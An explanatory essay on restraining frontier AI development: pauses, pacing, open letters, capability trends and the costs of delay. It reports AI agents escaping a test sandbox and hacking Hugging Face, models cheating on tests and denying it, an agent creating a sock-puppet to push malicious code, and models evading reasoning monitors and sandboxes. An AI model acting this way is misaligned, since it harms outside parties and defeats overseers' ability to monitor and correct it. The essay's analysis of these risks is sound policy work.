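# Whether AI development should be restrained by moral limits or by government, and who should set the limits

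## What it means to restrain AI development

Restraining AI development means slowing, limiting or stopping work on more capable AI when the people doing that work could continue. Campaigners have proposed this for years. In 2026 the idea gained support from senior staff at the companies that build the most capable systems, who asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Supporters fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it. Opponents object to what would be lost through delay and doubt that rivals, especially those in China, would hold back too. Even people who agree that AI needs limits disagree about whether developers' consciences and companies' promises can provide them, or whether only law can.

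### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so models lose the label as better ones arrive. It is built on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, developers give the network text and other data and have it predict what comes next. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, developers give the model tasks, score its attempts and strengthen the behaviour that scored well.

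Training or running an AI model takes computing power, or compute, which engineers often count in arithmetic operations. Compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Many proposals for restraint focus on compute because chips and buildings are much easier to find and count than ideas.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and society intend. More capable systems are not automatically aligned. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score, and a model may earn one in a way nobody wanted. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that such a mismatch may not show until the system has more autonomy or capability.

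Developers now use their current models to build the next ones, a practice called automated AI research. Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, produces 80% of the company's code. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that its model GPT-5.5 had helped tune the cluster of chips it ran on, and that one of the changes sped up its output by more than 20%. That same month, Anthropic described an agent built on its model Claude that studies how to supervise future, stronger models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). So automation can speed up safety research as well as capabilities. When each generation of models speeds up work on the next, this is called recursive self-improvement. Much of the 2026 debate is about how close that is.

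### What to restrain, and how far

Limits can apply to developing, releasing or using an AI model. Limits on development could include a cap on training compute or a rule against letting models run experiments on their successors without supervision. Limits on release let a developer train a model but control who gets access to it. The US government imposed some in mid-2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to split the launch of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. Limits on use forbid whoever operates the finished model, such as a hospital or an army, from using it for particular purposes.

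These categories overlap inside an AI company. The company can use an unreleased model to write its successor's code, so a rule that takes effect only at release does not restrict automated AI research.

Proposals also differ in how much they would stop, and for how long:

- A permanent ban rules out a kind of system for good.
- A pause is a temporary stop to the training of more capable models. Its length may be fixed in advance or depend on some condition.
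- Pacing lets capabilities advance, but at a rate held down so that safety work can keep up. Nobody has to stop, though somebody has to measure the rate.
- A stop triggered by a danger sign leaves development at full speed until a test or an incident reveals a serious hazard. OpenAI has a policy of this type. Nolan reports that the company has pledged to pause development at a risk level it calls "critical" until it can build better controls.

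### Conscience, promises and law

Anyone who proposes a limit also has to say what would make developers keep it. One answer is a moral constraint, a limit that someone keeps because crossing it would be wrong, whether or not a law requires it. An engineer who resigns rather than help train a model that seems dangerous is acting on a moral constraint. Such a constraint binds only those who accept it, and anyone who breaks it faces a bad conscience and perhaps the disapproval of colleagues. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an estimate that individual withdrawal slows the field only a little, because a large core of people who see no risk will stay, and cheaper computing will help them catch up.

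A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no authority can enforce as law. It applies only to the company that made it, and only for as long as that company chooses to keep it. A company that breaks its promise damages its reputation. The White House accord of 2026 is a voluntary commitment, even though the president called it "morally binding".

A legal restriction is a rule that a public authority makes and can enforce with fines, court orders or other penalties. It binds everyone in that authority's jurisdiction, including developers who think the rule is mistaken. However, a national law does little to restrain developers in other countries.

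### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The first widely known demand for a pause came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its open letter, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they did not, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. The pause got the attention, but the letter also proposed a form of pacing. It said "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models.

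The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a comparison of such statements, Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did. No leading laboratory paused. Later that year, company leaders signed a different statement that warned of human extinction from AI but called for no restrictions.

In October 2025 the same institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which made a much stronger demand with a narrower target. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supported building it. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* describes the change as an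 escalation from a temporary pause to a conditional prohibition. That seems right, though the 2025 text doesn't restrict frontier models that fall short of superintelligence. The prohibition has no end date, so it would be permanent if the two conditions were never met.

More than 50,000 people had signed the open letter when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right. The newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

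### The Hugging Face incident

The debate gained a concrete case in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models escaped and, by Nolan's account, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with the tests.

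METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had been running the models as a large number of agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 700 of them coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Early reports said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found instead that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored it.

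OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, so some hacking is unsurprising. The choice of a real company as the target and the coordination between supposedly separate agents are harder to explain. The incident is also relevant to the difference between limits on release and limits on development, because OpenAI said the stronger model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The company deactivated the prototype afterwards. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold, but by late July the company had not confirmed whether it had.

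Politicians responded quickly to the incident. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited escapes by both OpenAI and Anthropic models as grounds for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the recent incidents a "warning shot". Some commentators also changed their views. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that forcing companies to slow down had seemed premature before the hack, but that OpenAI in particular might now need to halt and fix its models.

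### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter Mowshowitz was discussing appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after the incident. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argue that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to back international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

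The letter asks for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. It sets no speed limit or date, and it does not name the danger sign that would show it was time to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Dean Ball of OpenAI did not claim to know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but he signed because he thought having no plan for one would be negligent.

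The list of signers grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by early August. A copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed along with several of the company's other founders, and has since argued at length for pacing. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, as did Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz considered SpaceX, which owns xAI, the notable absence from the list.

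The numbers are smaller when measured against the whole workforce. Mowshowitz cites a count that Andrew Trask made on the evening of publication, using staff totals from LinkedIn. By that count, 546 of 5,567 staff at Anthropic had signed (9.8%), compared with 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9%).

Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than these averages. Still, about half of the signatures came from one company, and a low share of signers on the first day is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

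Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, criticised the letter for "softpedaling". Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2 and 20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about its safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is soft but thinks it had to be so that people with very different views of the danger could sign. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders want a slowdown to be possible, but much weaker evidence that they want one now.

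Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that AI progress may soon require a slowdown that no single lab can risk starting.

### How fast capabilities are advancing

The best-known measure of the pace is METR's time horizon, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled professionals take to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

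A model's time horizon measures how hard a task it can manage, though people often misread it as how long the model can work unattended. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

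Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models had managed about one hour in March 2025.

METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold a year. The comparison depends on the tasks and the starting year. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The November rate is fast, but it is not a new acceleration compared with the 89-day figure.

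The growth rate has proved more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are far tidier than real work. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap had been widening. If that is right, the growth rate may not carry over to real research either.

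METR's own results partly support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for a choice of research direction.

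The more direct evidence on automated AI research comes from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

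Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Doubling the pace of research is also still some way from doing it without people. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, probably could not fully automate AI research, though METR was not certain.

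## The argument for slowing down

If AI systems are starting to speed up the work that produces their successors, developers have less time to make each generation safe before the next one arrives. The case for slowing down starts from that worry. Its supporters seldom set it out step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. The risk falls if safety work has more time.
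3. People would use the extra time well.
4. No cheaper measure would lower the risk as much.

Each premise of the argument for slowing down needs its own evidence, because someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still oppose a slowdown. They might expect companies to waste the extra time, or think that better monitoring would be enough.

### How serious the danger is

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave three evenings of lectures in Toronto, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which he called his most important sentence. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own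 goals and run the world, and that even Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

A week later, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them much. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he stressed he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

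*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He argued that being intelligent does not imply wanting what people want, and compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. The comparison explains the worry well, but it is weak evidence, because developers would train a superintelligence before supervising it, which a five-year-old cannot do with an adult.

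Tests of current models are more direct evidence. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models before release. In July 2026 it reported that all five models it had checked for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Christiano described a worse case from an AISI evaluation. By Field's account, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for accepting the code.

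People can still limit the harm if they catch such behaviour in time, but catching it is getting harder. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, the reasoning it writes down as it works, or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's December report, that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

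*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems that way. A monitor that reads a model's working gets no information when the model writes none. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving something out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

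AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

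A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt the premise. Cheating on a test is very different from taking over the world, and experts' estimates of how likely AI is to progress from one to the other are personal judgments. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July 2026 letter, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%. But *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Thomas calls the number very approximate and expects it to change from day to day.

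One reply is that the premise doesn't need an exact estimate of the risk. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes this case (Carlsmith, 2026). Its author, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Regulators expect the operators of nuclear plants and airliners to show in detail that their designs are safe, and Carlsmith thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to do at least as much. By that standard, uncertainty about the risk is a reason to hold back.

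Anthropic's Dario Amodei answers the sceptic differently in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable and equally misaligned group could have been catastrophic. He worries that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast assumes alignment will not improve much in the meantime. The evidence supports calling the risk serious but does little to settle whether the chance of disaster is nearer 2% or 90%.

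### Whether more time would lower the risk

Carlsmith divides what a society needs in order to develop AI safely into three factors:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

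Each factor depends on the other two. Suppose a company can control its current model and wants to train a stronger one. It first needs risk evaluation to determine whether its control methods will still work on the new model. If they won't, it needs the restraint to wait. Its researchers have to improve the methods during that time, or the company will face the same danger later. It then needs risk evaluation again to tell whether the methods have improved enough. A company that evaluates risk well but can't restrain itself will recognize the danger and train the model anyway.

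The argument for slowing down is that safety progress takes time, and without enough progress before each new generation of AI systems, the methods of control will eventually fail. AI systems can do some of the safety research, and Carlsmith thinks this will help a great deal because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. But how much research the systems get done still depends on how long they have.

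Automation could also take away the time that safety researchers have had to study each model before the next one arrives. When people did most of the work, that gap lasted months. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects that full automation would bring a leap as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months. That is a bold extrapolation, and METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that full automation has not arrived. But even a much smaller acceleration would leave less time for study.

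Delay is worthwhile only if the risk from AI falls fast enough to outweigh the dangers of waiting, so the speed of the fall matters more than how high the risk was to begin with. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, permanently ruins civilisation. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation should favour another year of delay if it cuts the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about people alive now, the required cut is about 1 percentage point.

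Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve such a reduction for several years, though maybe not for decades. That sounds plausible, but it is an intuition, because nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Christiano is less hopeful. According to Wells, he said in Toronto that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if governments slowed AI development sharply.

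The most common objection is that a slowdown would gain no time, because rivals would carry on. Carlsmith answers with an example of two countries. Suppose the first country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, and at 60% if its rival does. If the rival is racing, the first country has good reason to race as well. Now suppose the chance is only 10% if neither races. If the rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning is unlikely to be worth that.

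Carlsmith gives an example in which each side in the AI race does best by doing the same as the other. This makes the race a stag hunt, rather than the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, both sides can hold back without anyone forcing them to, as long as each expects the other to do so. Carlsmith admits that the example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, since that government would race regardless. So rivalry need not prevent a slowdown, but the example is not evidence that the actual rivals would cooperate.

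### What people would do with the time

Amodei used to think a slowdown would be a waste. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei writes, the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

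Two developments changed Amodei's mind in 2026. AI began to advance much faster from about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones, and the Hugging Face incident followed. Meanwhile, models had become worth studying, and he calls them an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what happens when developers don't. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

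A difficulty with this argument is that it would also favour waiting again. If the models of 2026 are better subjects than those of 2023, the models of 2028 should be better still. Amodei can reply that under pacing, developers keep training new models, so researchers keep getting better subjects. He can also reply that the critical level may now be so close that a later slowdown would come after models had reached it. Anyone who wants to halt training altogether can't make the first reply.

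Supporters of a slowdown have fairly specific plans for the extra time. Mowshowitz reproduces a list from Drake Thomas that includes better ways to see what is going on inside a model, stronger tools for controlling models, more automated alignment research and thorough investigations of individual incidents. Thomas also wants independent auditors to get plenty of practice overseeing AI companies before the stakes rise further.

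Christiano has a narrower plan. He told Patel that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety reasons, someone else might steal its work and race ahead. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Christiano thinks fixing the security problems would take months, possibly six to 12. He admits that few people share his view on pausing. His version of the third premise is easier to test than most, though, because he specifies what companies need to do and estimates how long it would take.

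AISI has carried out a small pause of its own. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, and it stopped its riskiest tests. As it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), it tightened the agents' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing. AISI used the time well, but it already knew how to fix the problem and had no competitors who might overtake it.

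Alignment might take far longer. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* raises the possibility that it needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before, so extra researchers cannot speed it up. If so, Amodei's year or two would achieve little. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems themselves will find the solution as they improve.

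Carlsmith argues that the first years of a slowdown would probably bring the biggest gains, because researchers would begin with the easiest unsolved problems. He also thinks developers should have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, rather than take one long pause and then resume the race as before. A company that wasted its time would then not get permission to move on.

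### Whether a cheaper measure would do

Even if a slowdown would work, it may not be the best option. Developers could instead keep their models in more secure environments, monitor them more closely or follow better safety practices, all without slowing development much.

A post on Anthropic's alignment research blog describes one such approach and calls the safeguards "bumpers." A developer expects some attempts at alignment to fail and relies on several independent checks to catch each failure so that it can try again. The post predicts that half a dozen or so bumpers could be enough to stop any model from getting past all of them at once.

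The post acknowledges that a developer that runs the same tests many times will tend to end up with models that pass them, whether or not the models are aligned, and that some misaligned models might actively work against the checks. It recommends bumpers as the best option available if capabilities keep advancing as fast as expected, which leaves open whether slowing down would be safer.

AISI's December findings count against relying on monitoring alone, since monitoring is less useful when a model can solve problems without showing its reasoning. Verma (2026) argues similarly about containment in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*. Companies quickly locked their systems down after the break-outs in the summer of 2026, but their ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what models could do. AISI judged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier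 AI development* (October 2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and proposed to help the industry develop better ones voluntarily.

Two other options could have fewer downsides than a general slowdown. Mowshowitz favours a rule that developers must spend a minimum share of their compute on safety, which would speed up safety work directly. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a company could label almost anything as safety research. Developers could also build narrower tools instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. These tools would offer many of the same benefits, though Carlsmith thinks they would fall further short than their supporters hope.

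This is the hardest premise to establish, because it compares measures that nobody has tried at full scale. AISI's results suggest that safeguards short of a slowdown are weakening, but it doesn't follow that a slowdown would do better. However, those safeguards need time to develop, so a modest slowdown might make them more effective.

### Halting, pacing and building the brakes

People use these premises to support three different conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international ban on building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that current methods give developers no reliable way to choose an AI system's goals. They expect that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again.

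Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Second World War to show that an effort on this scale is possible. According to figures that Carlsmith cites from them, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The comparison shows how much governments can do once they agree that they face a mortal threat, but they don't yet agree that AI is one.

Amodei wants to start pacing now. His plan has three steps:

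- **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for others.
- **Democratic coordination:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
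- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei has since proposed legislation for some of this. The steps need not come strictly in order.

The July 2026 letter asks only for the ability to slow down later, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". According to Mowshowitz, Dean Ball said that he and most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". This means many of them are fairly content with the current speed and want to prevent a sudden acceleration.

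The three conclusions need very different things to be true:

| | Halt until the danger is solved | Pace now | Build the brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | Very high if anyone builds superintelligence | High enough to justify some delay today | High enough that a slowdown may become necessary |
| Effect of more time | The risk keeps falling throughout the halt, perhaps for decades | The risk falls noticeably within a year or two | More time may help at some point |
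| Use of the time | People can solve the problem without training stronger models | Companies do safety work that they would otherwise skip or rush | Nobody has to decide yet |
| Cheaper measures | None is enough, and neither is pacing | None does as much at the current speed | They may fail |

Carlsmith's figures give a rough idea of the difference. If each year of delay must lower the risk by one percentage point to be justified, a two-year slowdown has to lower it by two points and a 20-year halt by 20, which is impossible unless the risk starts at 20% or more. With the lower threshold of 0.1 points a year, a 20-year halt has to lower the risk by only two points. A long halt is therefore much easier to defend for someone who gives great weight to future generations or who is very pessimistic about AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares are.

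Carlsmith warns that a halt can do harm if the standard for ending it is very high, such as the scientific consensus that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence requires. At some point, he argues, another year of waiting may add more danger from other sources than it removes from AI. He also doubts that governments could sustain a ban for decades while political leaders changed and research on algorithms continued out of sight.

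It takes much less certainty to justify building the brakes than to justify a worldwide halt. Someone who thinks each of the four premises has a 70% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, would put the chance that all four are true at about 24%. To support a worldwide halt on that basis, they would have to argue that the stakes are high enough to justify one at those odds. But a 24% chance of needing brakes is a good reason to have some, provided that they are cheap to build and governments don't misuse them.

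However, anyone who plans to build the brakes but wait to use them is also assuming that a clear warning will come in time. AISI's findings make that less certain, because overseers may see less as the danger grows if models get better at hiding what they do. Christiano's worry about theft also suggests that a slowdown could get harder the longer companies put it off. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has already concluded that it is irrational for anyone at a frontier company to keep working on capabilities. Mowshowitz did not agree in August 2026, but he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

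## What delay would cost and how to weigh it

Slowing AI development would have downsides even if every rival slowed down too. People would wait longer for whatever benefits the technology brings, and some would die before getting them. A pause might also end in a sudden jump in capabilities, or guard against a danger that was never real. Most serious supporters of a slowdown accept these downsides. The debate is over how large they are and how much the delay would improve safety.

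### Cures and growth that arrive later

Amodei wants to slow AI down, but he also expects more from it than most people do. In his September essay, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a slowdown delays such cures by a year, more people will die, as his father did, before a cure for their disease arrives.

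How much a delay in AI development would hurt patients depends on what happens after a drug is discovered. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval system, and that a surge of AI-designed drugs could overload it. If approval always takes eight years, discovering a drug a year later means curing people a year later. But if drugs are already queuing for approval, a year's delay in discovery delays the cure by less than a year. A government could also slow frontier AI while speeding up drug approval.

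Delay would also have an economic cost. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers a case in which AI raises annual growth in income per person from 2%, the American average for the past 150 years, to 10%. Jones, a Stanford economist, chose the high figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt. At those rates, a one-year delay would leave incomes about 7% lower than without the delay, for as long as the fast growth lasted.

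A pause in training would leave people with the models they already have. Hospitals and laboratories could keep finding uses for these models, so we would lose only the extra good that more capable models would have done.

### The overhang argument

Suppose governments stop developers from training larger models for two years, but factories keep making chips and the world's stock doubles each year. When the pause ends, a developer with the same share of the chips can train a model with four times as much compute as before. This build-up of unused capacity is called an overhang. Capabilities that would have arrived in several steps might arrive in one, and safety researchers and the public would have no chance to learn from the steps in between.

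Better algorithms can cause an overhang too. Carlsmith notes that if research on them continues undetected during a pause, each chip that escapes the restrictions becomes more useful to whoever has it, which may limit how long a pause can last.

The overhang argument is strongest against a pause that ends on a fixed date with nothing to follow it. Governments could instead raise the limit on compute gradually, or restrict chip production as well as training. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, though they would still want them for running existing models. A bad overhang means that dangerous capabilities arrive more abruptly, but not necessarily earlier, than they would have without a pause. For the pause to be worthwhile, the safety work done during it has to be worth more than the lost practice with intermediate models.

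### If the danger is not real

A slowdown could also turn out to have been unnecessary. In that case, companies would have spent money on compliance and patients would have waited for treatments needlessly. Amodei says Anthropic supported only transparency rules at first, partly because laws written before the risks were clear might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers.

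Bostrom (2026) suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people who thought an early pause had been pointless would be less willing to pause later, when it might help. He also worries that a short pause could become a permanent ban.

However, counting the possibility of a false alarm twice would be a mistake. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has already allowed for a 90% chance that things go well without a delay. Taking a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary isn't an error in itself, any more than buying fire insurance for a house that never burns down. The decision should depend on how much would be lost by waiting and whether developers can find out early that the danger is smaller than they feared.

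### Resilience before restraint

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the debate about speed distracts from more useful work. They accept that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capabilities. They want to prioritise serious institutional reform and resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

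Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the obstacle, but think the second group should go on to ask how to make them faster. They make a similar complaint about critics of the AI industry who treat slowing capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. They think these critics share the companies' assumption that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

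They also doubt that AI is as close to automating research as its results on checkable tasks suggest. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. If that weakness lasts, institutions will have more time to adapt even if no one slows AI down.

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" includes inventions as important as electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response, says the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be right but isn't a reason to think the essay is false.

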